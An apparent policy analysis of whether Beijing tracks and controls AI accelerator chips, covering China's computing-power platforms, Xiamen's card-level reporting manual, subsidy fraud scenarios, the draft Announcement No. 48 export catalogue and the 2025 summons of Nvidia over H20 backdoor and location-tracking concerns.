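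Companies that run cards for their own use apparently don't have to join, since the plan covers only "public" computing power. The ministry addressed its cover notice to provincial authorities and the big telecoms carriers. Shanghai's city government recruits suppliers through an open call for partners (2026). Companies that volunteer must connect to the city's platform and report the type and amount of computing power they have. Under a March 2026 Shanghai notice, companies can also apply to run an industry hub, and the city will normally accept only one per industry.

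A company like ByteDance, whose largest domestic chip supplier is Huawei, could therefore keep its internal clusters off the network. The largest buyers probably hold a good part of the best hardware, so Beijing would be unlikely to leave these clusters out if scarcity were pushing it to count every accelerator.

The 2026 hub scheme puts some pressure on middlemen. Companies that resell other people's computing power must register with a hub to qualify, which gives officials a list of resellers. The list covers resellers of computing time, so it would not include a trader who sells physical servers.

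By December 2025 the national platform had collected 1.02 million identifiers from 136 providers with a combined capacity of 117 EFLOPS, according to CAICT. The institute estimates that China has more than 7,000 providers, so about 2% had connected. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for all AI computing power at the end of 2025. On that basis the platform had reached about 7% of capacity, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since CAICT's total could include ordinary computing and CAICT doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic.

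The 1.02 million identifiers don't show how many accelerators are on the network. They average 7,500 per provider, far too many for one per pool, but there is not necessarily one per chip either. The total mixes identifiers for all resources with identifiers for currently available resources, so the same machine might appear twice, and a container can also have an identifier.

Separate trial networks run by the three big carriers had delivered more than 16 million card-hours in total (a card-hour is one card working for one hour). A centre with 10,000 cards could supply that in about 67 days. The network existed by the end of 2025 but was still small, and Shanghai was still advertising for hubs and suppliers through the first half of 2026.

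*织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature, reports a claim by the operator of a supercomputing hub in Zhengzhou, which has tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators, that this kind of scheduling works. The operator said that moving work between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised utilisation across its network from under 50% to full load. It has an interest in saying so, and "full load" is hard to take literally. But if even half of the improvement is real, it came from knowing which centres had spare capacity, and a running total for each centre is enough to show that.

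### A city that lists every card

Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, asks for much more detail. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is the technical manual for centres that report to the city's computing platform. Every day, a centre sends a list of its accelerator cards that gives each card's ID, make, model and performance figure, and the ID of the server that holds it. The server list gives the pool each server belongs to. The cards in the manual's examples are Huawei's.

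The centre also names its customers and gives their official organisation codes and industries. For each customer, it reports how much computing power they used that day on Chinese and on Nvidia hardware, and how busy their processors, memory, storage and network connections were each hour.

The list of individual cards in the Xiamen manual is the nearest thing to card-by-card tracing in China's computing platforms. It counts against a simple version of the paperwork view, in which officials are satisfied with totals. But the manual describes the purpose only as centralised management of computing resources. It also covers just one city and doesn't show how many centres comply.

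However, all the information comes from the centre. The manual doesn't require the card ID to be the manufacturer's serial number, so a centre could presumably use any number from its own database. The centre's software signs each report with a secret key distributed by the platform. The signature shows that the report came from someone who holds the centre's key and that nobody altered it on the way, but a report listing 3,000 invented cards would also have a valid signature.

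In the manual, the "GPU usage rate" for a whole centre means the share of its capacity that it has rented out. If a centre has 100 PFLOPS and customers have rented 50, the rate is 50%, even if the customers are running nothing. The hourly figures for each customer measure how hard the processors are working.

### Vouchers, quotas and idle racks

Subsidies give officials another reason to count chips. Local governments give small companies vouchers to spend on computing power, according to *算力服务平台能力评估* (2026), a proposed standard for rating computing platforms. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, offers computing subsidies and electricity rebates, and has a 2 billion yuan industrial fund that invests partly in power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).

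This kind of funding attracts fraud, since a provider and a customer could agree to claim a voucher for work that never happened. To catch them, an auditor would want the contract, proof of payment and the metered card-hours. Xiamen already has a separate reporting channel for contracts, with fields for uploaded files. A signature from a card would prove that the card exists, but not that the customer used it.

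Enforcing domestic-chip rules, such as the planned 80% share and the reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, requires counting chips by manufacturer. Inspectors can easily do this on a visit, because Huawei and Nvidia cards look different. Applications to import Nvidia chips already name the buyers.

To deal with empty data centres, Beijing has counted racks, the cabinets that hold servers. A 2024 plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a target of 60% average rack occupancy by the end of 2025. In principle, cities with occupancy below 50% should not plan new large data centres. The government made this decision about where to put a great deal of computing power without counting chips. Rack occupancy is a crude measure, since a full rack may hold old or idle machines.

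The table lists what each purpose requires and the simplest method that could meet that requirement, starting with paperwork and using chip-level features only where other methods fail.

| Purpose | Information needed | Simplest method that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets new cards | Orders and deliveries | Chipmakers' sales records |
| Matching users with spare capacity | Free capacity, type and location of each pool | Platform monitoring |
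| Paying vouchers and subsidies | Customer, contract and card-hours | Contracts, checked against platform monitoring |
| Enforcing a domestic share or a foreign-chip ban | Number of cards by make | Purchase records and visits |
| Approving Nvidia imports | Buyer, quantity and intended use | Import applications |
| Deciding where to allow new data centres | Share of racks in use | Operators' returns |
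| Finding cards that customers rent but don't use | Hourly activity for each customer | Platform monitoring |
| Finding cards that have moved or that two centres both claim | Identity and place of each card | Serial-number register and visits, or chip-level features where visits are impractical |

A chip's individual identity matters only in the last row, which is also the only one where somebody is trying to hide hardware. This suggests that fraud is a stronger reason for tracing than shortage, although the shortage makes the fraud more profitable.

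### Ten thousand cards, three thousand missing

Suppose that a data centre tells its city government that it has 10,000 Ascend 950DT cards. At about 1 PFLOPS each, using FP8 numbers, they would provide 10 EFLOPS. (This assumes that the supernode figure for the 950 series holds for the 950DT.) At 250,000 yuan a card, the hardware would cost 2.5 billion yuan. But only 7,000 of the cards are in use. The 3,000 idle cards are worth 750 million yuan and have a combined TPP of about 24 million, twice the level at which Washington wants to license access.

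The cards may lack customers, in which case the centre has good reason to say so, because it wants to rent them out. It reports 7 EFLOPS sold and 3 EFLOPS free, and the platform sends it work without officials needing to identify individual cards.

Or a customer may have rented the 3,000 cards and left them idle, perhaps because it feared that it couldn't get any later. The centre's headline rate would then be 100%. Platform monitoring would catch the problem if it covered activity as well as rentals, because the hourly records would show that the customer's processors did almost nothing all day. If a single customer had instead rented all 10,000 cards and was using 7,000, its average activity would be about 70%, and officials would know how much was going to waste but not which cards were responsible.

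A customer could hide idle cards by running pointless calculations on them. Signed messages from the chips wouldn't expose this unless they described the programs in a way that officials could judge.

If the centre has instead secretly sold 3,000 of its 10,000 cards to a trader, it could still send the platform a list of 10,000 every morning, with false entries showing as much use for the missing cards as for the rest. Platform monitoring might catch this by accident if a customer requested 8,000 cards at once and the job failed. A careful centre would avoid this by claiming that a friendly company had rented the missing 3,000.

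Electricity use can be checked without relying on the centre's software. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2026) includes computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks in its energy inspections, and a centre with 10,000 of these cards would probably be well above that size. If each card used about a kilowatt, including its share of the power for the server and cooling (an invented but plausible figure), the centre would use 7 megawatts instead of 10 without the missing 3,000. That gap would be a good reason to visit, though it would not show whether the cards were absent or switched off. Other governments are interested in the same check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

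A visit would quickly show whether a large share of a centre's cards were missing. Suppose Huawei gives an inspector the serial numbers of the 10,000 cards it delivered, and she picks some at random and asks to see them. If 30% are missing, the chance that 13 randomly chosen cards are all there is about 0.7¹³, or just under 1%. She would therefore have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing card, and the check might take an afternoon.

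Small thefts are much harder to find this way. If only 100 of the 10,000 cards were missing, she would need to check about 450 to have the same chance. The method also fails if the centre can borrow cards for the day, or if somebody has copied the serial numbers onto other cards.

Inspecting each of China's roughly 7,000 providers once a year would take about 28 visits per working day nationwide, or about one for each provincial telecoms office. This is only a rough guide, because many providers have several sites and some have no accelerators. But the workload doesn't look impossible for a government that already inspects the same buildings for energy use.

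Chip-level features would do better in some respects. A verifier in Beijing could send a fresh random number to all 10,000 cards every day and count how many signed it, without anyone having to travel. If the trader had unplugged the 3,000 missing cards, only 7,000 would reply, and even a shortfall of 100 would be obvious.

But if the 3,000 cards were online in their new home, the centre might pass the questions on to them and return genuine signatures. Location checks can limit this. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the round trip to a card that has moved 1,000 kilometres away takes at least a hundredth of a second longer, but a move across town would add too little delay to notice.

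Identifying individual cards is most valuable when two centres claim the same ones. Suppose the 3,000 cards are in one city, but a sister company in another city has also declared them to collect a second subsidy. Each city's records would look fine, but a national register would expose the fraud at once if both companies had to give the true serial numbers. If each company could make up its own card IDs, as Xiamen's manual seems to allow, the register would show 6,000 different cards. Either a signature tied to a certificate from Huawei or a visit to both sites on the same day would prevent that.

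The centre might also have substituted cheaper cards. At the September prices, buying the 950PR instead of the 950DT would save about 510 million yuan on 3,000 cards. If each chip could produce a signed statement of its model, the swap would be obvious immediately. A test program would probably reveal it too, because Huawei designed the two cards for different kinds of work.

### What the shortage does for each view

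The paperwork view fits this evidence best, provided that it includes platform software as well as paperwork. The ministry built its network to reduce waste, assigned codes to pools and left private clusters alone. When officials need to know more, they have ways to find out without relying on the chip itself. Some do want card-level information, and Xiamen collects it by asking for it.

The shortage of computing power is a weak argument for the stepping-stone view, and fraud or exports would be a better starting point. Xiamen's list could still plausibly lead to chip-level tracing. The city could require centres to report the unique identifier that the industry standard already requires for each chip, and later ask for a signature from the card. That would be a fairly small change to the platform, and the high price of cards gives subsidy offices some reason to want it. MIIT's plan, the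 hub scheme and the Xiamen manual don't include it.

Supporters can also point out that China wants other countries to take an interest in its identifiers. In January 2026 its three big carriers submitted *Proposed new work item M.cpii* (2026) to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, asking it to work on the management of computing-power identifiers. The MIIT plan also asks industry associations and supporting organisations to promote the Chinese approach abroad. If two governments used the same format, they could compare registers more easily, but they would still have to decide whether to believe the entries.

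The refusal view depends much less on shortage, since an official who fears foreign access to Chinese chips will fear it whether chips are scarce or plentiful. However, Xiamen's platform fits poorly with the strict form of the view. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the platform could learn the make, model and server of every card on the list, along with the customers' names and how busy they were, without accessing the chips themselves. To guard against this, the city has the reports encrypted with Chinese ciphers and sent to a Chinese platform. Officials there evidently think a detailed central list is worth the risk as long as it stays under Chinese control, which is roughly consistent with the moderate form of the view.

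## Does Beijing want to control where Ascend chips go?

So far, Beijing's export rules deal mostly with the risk that foreigners will learn how to design chips like the Ascend or run them in very large groups, rather than with who ends up with the chips. If Beijing cares which Malaysian or Egyptian company gets an Ascend server, it might want the chip itself to report its location. The case for such tracing features ought to be strongest abroad, beyond the reach of Beijing's inspectors.

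### What Announcement No. 48 would control

China has a control list for dual-use items, in addition to its technology export catalogue, which covers know-how. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), an English translation of the rules, defines dual-use items as goods, technologies and services that have civilian uses and also either have military uses or add to military potential. The dual-use list is normally the relevant one for a company that ships a physical machine.

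On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, their draft revision of the catalogue. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that they could export with a licence. The entries on chips and computing clusters are all in the licence group.

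Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide to the package, lists "certain AI chip design technologies" along with memory chip design. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* more specifically names the design of 2.5- and 3-dimensional AI chips and 3-dimensional flash memory. In a 2.5-dimensional design, several pieces of silicon sit side by side on a base with very dense wiring between them. In a 3-dimensional design, they sit on top of each other. Designers use both methods to put memory close to the processor. The methods also let a company build one large processor from several smaller pieces, which helps a firm that can't buy the newest manufacturing equipment.

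The cluster entries apply to groups of more than 10,000 accelerator cards that meet certain performance thresholds. They cover the links between cards, the software that schedules communication, ways of dividing work among different kinds of chip, and fault tolerance, which means keeping a job going when parts fail. If each card failed once every five years on average (an invented figure), a cluster of 10,000 would lose five or six cards a day. The cards in a large training run work in step, so one failure can hold up all the others. China's individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese companies have had to learn how to compensate by using more of them.

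Most foreign customers would never reach the threshold, which would take ten of Huawei's 1,024-processor supernodes. Huawei could presumably give the buyer of a single supernode any software or training without applying for a licence under this entry.

ChinaTalk says the chip and cluster entries seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property rather than state security. It also says the catalogue has become a list of technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Beijing has used the list for leverage before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times. Leverage is a less convincing motive for listing chip design, since China doesn't dominate the world market for AI chips and can't fully supply its own.

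### A finished card falls outside the draft

The Ministry of Commerce told journalists that the draft's controls did not cover products made with the listed technologies, in answers that the technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted in Chinese. Huawei could therefore ship an Ascend 910C to Cairo without a licence under the catalogue, even if the chip's design was on the list. In that case, it would need a licence only to send the design files.

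The draft is stricter about solar power, where it would also cover certain key equipment for making polysilicon, wafers and solar cells when that equipment embodies a listed technology. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that the technology catalogue doesn't usually include equipment. So the ministry was willing to add hardware for solar power but chose not to for computing. The comparison is not exact, because the solar equipment is used for manufacturing, and its nearest equivalent in computing would be a machine for making chips. Even so, if officials had been very worried about where Ascend cards were going, this was an obvious chance to act.

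If Huawei sold 2,000 Ascend cards to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, along with some help using them, the draft would treat the cards and the help differently.

| Part of the deal | Treatment under the draft catalogue |
|---|---|
| The cards and servers | No licence |
| Files showing how to design a 2.5- or 3-dimensional AI chip | Licence |
| Know-how for running the 2,000 cards together | No licence under the cluster entries |
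| The same know-how for a cluster of 12,000 cards | Licence, if it meets the performance thresholds |
| An unreleased model with more than 2 trillion parameters, installed on the buyer's machines | Licence |
| The same model, which the buyer uses over the internet | No licence |

*China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the same pattern in AI and biotechnology, where the proposals separate reusable capabilities from the products and services built on them. An Ascend card is a product, and a foreign buyer can use or resell it without learning how to make another.

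The ministry's assurance applies only to the technology catalogue, so an exporter would still have to check a large Ascend system against the dual-use list. Officials extend that list fairly often. In the same October package they added or revised controls on items related to drones, tunnel boring machines and dredgers, but Akin's account of the package includes no new dual-use control on AI chips. If Beijing decided to control the chips themselves, it would probably use this list.

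The new catalogue was still a proposal in early December 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The public had until 15 November to comment. Officials published the draft of the previous revision on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the two ministries put the changes into force on 15 July with Announcement No. 28 of 2025. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect around late April 2027, though they could change before then.

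### What exporters already have to report

The interim registration requirement in Announcement No. 48 has applied since 16 October, even to exports that were already under way. Exporters must register if they sell the technology to a foreign entity, license it for use abroad, or transfer ownership or control of it to a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that this registration is different from a licence. The ministry collects the information but has not yet banned or restricted the listed technologies. It says it wants to understand export demand, manage exports better and guard against possible risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which officials set up an interim register while the draft was still open for comment.

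An exporter has to name the recipient and the end use, give the technology's code, and explain any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks exports without a contract may mean releasing code publicly or sharing it within a group of companies. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so a company that wants to hide a deal can decide that it isn't.

Better hardware would do little to stop an engineer from copying a chip design onto a laptop, because the file has no processor of its own to sign a message or answer a server. The rule on changes of control raises a similar difficulty. ChinaTalk connects it to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. If a foreign company bought a Chinese chip designer in the same way, it would gain the technology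 without any of the chips already sold being moved.

The draft does include one test based on computing power. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. At about 1 PFLOPS a card, 10,000 Ascend 950s would take 116 days to do that many calculations at full speed, or nearly a year at a third of full speed. A ministry that doubted a developer's figures could ask for the cluster's logs, which would be harder to fake if the chips kept a signed record of their work.

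But officials have little need for this at the moment. ChinaTalk, using estimates from Epoch AI, reported in October that no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. The entry also applies to models with at least 2 trillion parameters and to models that rank in the global top ten by various measures. Officials can check both criteria without counting calculations.

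### The easier route for Chinese-run centres

According to the ministry, the automatic licences for Chinese-run computing centres abroad would let a company export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. A Chinese developer that installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad could also qualify.

This arrangement suggests that Beijing wants a kind of control that depends on who runs the data centre, which a location check can't establish. If Alibaba had a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, next door to a Malaysian competitor's, location checks on chips in the two buildings would give practically the same reading. If Alibaba later sold its building with everything in it, the legal position could change completely without any chips moving.

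Beijing also proposes to approve overseas "tape-out" and manufacturing automatically. Tape-out is the step at which a designer hands a finished design to the factory. It involves sending out some of a chip company's most sensitive files, so a government mainly interested in secrecy would presumably want to examine the transfer closely. The most likely reason for automatic approval is the shortage, since some designers still depend on foreign factories.

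The ministry also promised easier treatment for technology exports that support cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Officials who want Chinese technology to spread among friendly countries have a reason not to make it unattractive to buyers.

### What a customs officer can see

Physical chips still have to pass through customs. On 15 April 2026 the General Administration of Customs announced two new fields on the export declaration, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). One is for an identification code for goods subject to a ban, restriction or other control, and the other is for further details about those goods. Exporters must fill in the fields only under certain conditions, and the stated aim is to get them to declare goods properly.

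The code should make it easier for customs to sort shipments by legal category. An officer would learn less from it about an ordinary Ascend server, because the technology catalogue doesn't control finished servers. The bulletin's summary also doesn't mention serial numbers. If the declaration doesn't include them, it could record that 250 servers left for Malaysia but wouldn't help anyone recognise one of them two years later.

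In the October package the Ministry of Commerce and customs also revised the procedures for holding and questioning shipments that may contain dual-use items. Together, these changes give Beijing most of what it would need to control exports of AI chips. It would still have to add the chips to the dual-use list, and exporters would then have to declare them in existing fields.

An exporter could lie, as somebody apparently did with the "storage chassis" from Malaysia. A chip-level feature would be little help at the port, because a server in a crate has no power or network connection and so can't sign anything. The officer could open the crate and read the label, or spend some time setting the machine up. Otherwise, the chip could report its position only after someone had installed it abroad, too late to stop the shipment.

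### Few Ascend chips have gone abroad

There have been few Ascend exports to trace in any case. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered the Ascend 910B, by then an older model, in the low thousands to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but that nobody had signed a deal. Even an export order of 5,000 would have equalled about 0.6% of Huawei's shipments in China that year.

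In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend equipment by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later without explaining why. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Buyers in Egypt and Malaysia showed interest in Ascend chips in 2026, but Huawei said in September that it lacked the capacity for a full expansion abroad. This is credible because prices in China were rising fast. Beijing doesn't need a rule to keep the chips in the country while Huawei can sell all of them there.

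On 13 May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave foreign buyers another reason to hesitate. It issued guidance naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, which it presumes were designed or made in violation of American export rules. General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, selling, financing, using or servicing an item if they know it is the product of such a violation. A company in Kuala Lumpur that installed a 910B could therefore face American penalties, even if no American took part in the sale.

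The bureau originally declared in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. The new wording was less threatening, but the legal argument was much the same. On 21 May, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to do so, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A buyer could face action from Washington for using the chips, or from Beijing for giving them up to comply with Washington.

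### Little sign of diversion

There is little public evidence that anyone has diverted Ascend chips. The well-documented cases involve Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and there is no comparable case of Ascend cards being found in Russia or Iran. Some grey-market resale inside China is likely, because the cards gain value every month and that attracts traders. But a company that sells its used servers is usually doing nothing wrong, and officials care mainly when the seller has claimed a subsidy or is still reporting the cards to a city platform.

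The absence of known cases is weak evidence that diversion doesn't happen. Few Ascend chips are abroad, and the journalists and American officials who investigate smuggling are mostly looking for Nvidia chips. If a few dozen Ascend cards had gone from a reseller in Shenzhen to a laboratory in Tehran, quite possibly nobody outside the deal would know.

It is also unclear whether such a sale would count as diversion. An Nvidia chip in Shanghai may be there in violation of American law, but the draft catalogue has no rule about where finished Ascend cards may go. Sending one to Tehran might therefore breach only Huawei's sales contract. Officials would have to decide which places were off limits before location checks could be of much use to Beijing.

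### What tracing would gain, and what it would cost

If Beijing wanted to follow the 2,000 cards to Kuala Lumpur, it might have several motives, and a tracing feature would serve some of them better than others.

Scarcity is the simplest motive for control, but it is a reason to block exports rather than to track chips after they are sold. Beijing could block exports by telling Huawei not to sell abroad. Once chips had been exported, a thief would probably find some of the best prices for them in China, and any smuggled back would slightly ease the shortage.

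Tracking would also do little to keep Huawei's designs secret. A rival chip company or a foreign intelligence service would need only a few cards to take apart and see how Huawei had built them, and it could keep those cards offline. If 3% of the 2,000 cards broke down in a normal year (another invented figure), 60 would stop reporting, more than one a week. Officials in Beijing would have no easy way to tell which card had stopped because it was in a laboratory. A rival could also avoid the tracking altogether by buying a card in Shenzhen.

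A location feature would be most useful for detecting resale to an embarrassing customer. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, sends a request to each card sold there and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds. The card must then be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out Tehran and Moscow but not Jakarta, so a sale to a neighbouring country could go unnoticed. The check also wouldn't catch a Kuala Lumpur company that kept the cards and rented them over the internet to the customer Beijing was worried about.

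American sanctions give buyers a reason to avoid tracing, since Washington could use a leaked register of Ascend users against them. Some buyers might also worry that, if their cards reported regularly, Chinese officials could see which companies had switched them off after an American warning and might ask whether those companies had broken the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. There is no sign that officials plan to do this, but a cautious lawyer for a buyer in, say, Malaysia would consider the risk.

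Foreign customers may not want a chip that Beijing can track, just as Chinese customers don't want one that Washington can track. China's regulators have objected to tracking in Nvidia's chips, and if Huawei built it into exported Ascends, American salespeople could quote those objections to its customers. The problem would be worse if the feature could also shut down the chip. Some buyers presumably consider Huawei because they fear Washington will cut off their supply, and they would gain little by letting another government shut down machines they already own.

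Huawei could reduce the distrust by letting the customer hold the records. A Malaysian bank, for example, might want proof that its servers contained genuine Ascend cards with unmodified firmware. That would be a useful security product, but Beijing wouldn't learn where the chips were unless the bank shared the results.

### Which view gains

These rules mostly support the paperwork view, though they also show how little Beijing has tried to control where finished chips go. The registration form and the new customs fields both depend on honest exporters, so the ministry may find that its register misses the deals it most needs to know about. A feature in a chip couldn't track those deals either, because they are transfers of know-how.

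This weakens the stepping-stone view, because exports seemed to offer the best reason for Beijing to want location features. That reason could become stronger if Huawei had chips to spare and sold tens of thousands abroad, and Beijing put them on the dual-use list with conditions on who could have them. Chinese officials would then face much the same problem as the Bureau of Industry and Security does now. They would probably begin with end-user certificates, in which the buyer promises not to pass the goods on. American officials also began with paperwork, and people became interested in hardware because of smuggling.

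The rules show that the objection isn't unique to Beijing, but they barely test the refusal view, which is about what Beijing would let foreigners read. Malaysia or Egypt could make the same complaint about an Ascend chip that reported to China, and might object just as strongly if the reports also went to Washington. A reciprocal deal covering every Ascend and Nvidia chip in the world would apply to machines in countries that had no part in negotiating it, and their governments would have to agree before inspectors could visit.

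## Do China's security reviews favour or rule out tracing features?

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the risk that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, could be tracked or shut down remotely. A buyer in Malaysia or Egypt might make the same complaint about an Ascend chip that reported to China. Meanwhile, Chinese security bodies were writing standards that give Chinese chips unique identities and cryptographic keys, which a tracing system would need. These positions are consistent if Beijing was objecting to foreign control of the chips, but not if it was objecting to tracking itself.

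### What Washington had proposed

Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification in advanced chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Tom Cotton's Senate version would give exporters 180 days to fit the first location mechanisms, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found outside its licensed location. The American government would therefore verify chips' locations using results passed on by exporters.

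The White House took up the idea in its AI Action Plan that July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reproduces the passage, which asks officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The word "existing" can't have helped Nvidia in Beijing, because it implies that some chips already on sale have such features.

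The House bill is less strict than it sounds because its definition of a location mechanism includes physical checks as well as software, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group that supports the bill, claims that location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is fair for a simple timing check, which reveals a chip's rough distance but not what work it is doing.

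A Chinese official would still struggle to see the checks as a neutral anti-smuggling measure. The same group argues that the checks would help American chips win customers who might otherwise buy Chinese ones. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft dated 15 July, opens with the view that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI ecosystem.

The bill has strong support but has moved slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, and a supporter quoted by the committee said it would deny America's adversaries access to computing power. In July 2026 an article republished in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that senators were expected to add the bill to the annual defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes put forward by the defence bill's managers,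 though much was still in flux. A year after Beijing summoned Nvidia over the idea, location verification was still not a legal requirement.

By then the Senate had passed a different anti-smuggling bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). That approach relies on employees or traders to report smuggling and does not require a tracing feature in the chip.

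### The summons

On 21 July 2025, before the Cyberspace Administration commented, the Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might have deliberately built backdoors into some chips, devices and software, and might control them by sending particular signals. It suggested that people in key confidential posts use domestic operating systems and "domestically developed controllable chips".

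The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia ten days later. In its notice, translated by Geopolitechs, the agency said that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown was already mature. It therefore required Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials.

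The regulator gave no evidence in the notice that the H20 contained any of this technology. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported a stronger accusation, that the regulator had asserted the chip had a backdoor vulnerability because of built-in tracking and shutdown technologies. In the translated notice, however, the regulator bases its argument on what lawmakers wanted and what Nvidia was able to build.

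Location tracking was also an odd reason to worry about the H20. The Action Plan's location checks were meant to keep advanced chips out of countries such as China, but Nvidia made the H20 for sale there. Washington would have learned little more from a check than that a lawful export had arrived. Remote shutdown was a more reasonable worry. The Trump administration had banned H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, and Chinese buyers could easily imagine it changing its mind again and wanting to switch off the chips it had allowed to be sold.

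A summons is a fairly mild measure under Chinese law. The three laws that the regulator cited, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, let officials summon a company's executives when they find a significant risk. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for the company at 500,000 yuan, slightly less than the price of two Ascend 950DT cards in September 2026.

The more serious threat was a cybersecurity review, a formal procedure that can close off part of the market. Thirteen ministries and other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, take part in the review system. If they think a product, service or data-processing activity may affect national security, the Cybersecurity Review Office can ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a top-level Communist Party body, to approve a review.

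China's regulator opened a security review of products from the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed them on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it. In July 2025 Nvidia faced only the possibility of such a review.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. The denial addressed remote shutdown but not really location tracking, because a timing check can locate a chip without controlling it or reading its data.

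Nvidia published a longer reply the following week in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* is aimed at Washington at least as much as Beijing. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US National Security Agency initiative that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the government. Researchers found basic flaws in the design, and Nvidia argues that the existence of government access alone put users off.

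In its post, Nvidia argues only against backdoors and remote disabling, although Tom's Hardware presents the post as a plea to American policymakers to drop tracking features as well. The only location feature Nvidia discusses is "find my phone", which it accepts because it is optional software that the user controls. By this standard, a bank could use location checks on its own servers, but neither Washington nor Beijing could require them.

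Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since compulsory features that frighten Chinese customers would reduce its sales. But the argument about kill switches doesn't depend on that interest and would apply equally well to a Huawei chip.

Chinese state media still doubted the security of Nvidia's chips. On 1 August *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proof" in a commentary titled "Nvidia, How Can We Trust You?", according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*. Later that month Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Its objections went beyond security, as it told consumers that they could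 decline to buy a chip that was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", as quoted in The Sun.

### What happened to the orders

Over the next few weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest against its use in government and national-security work by state enterprises or private companies, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

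In September the Cyberspace Administration went further with another Nvidia chip, telling firms including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that companies can also use for AI, and several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The *Financial Times* first reported that the order covered all Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word "all", as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction.

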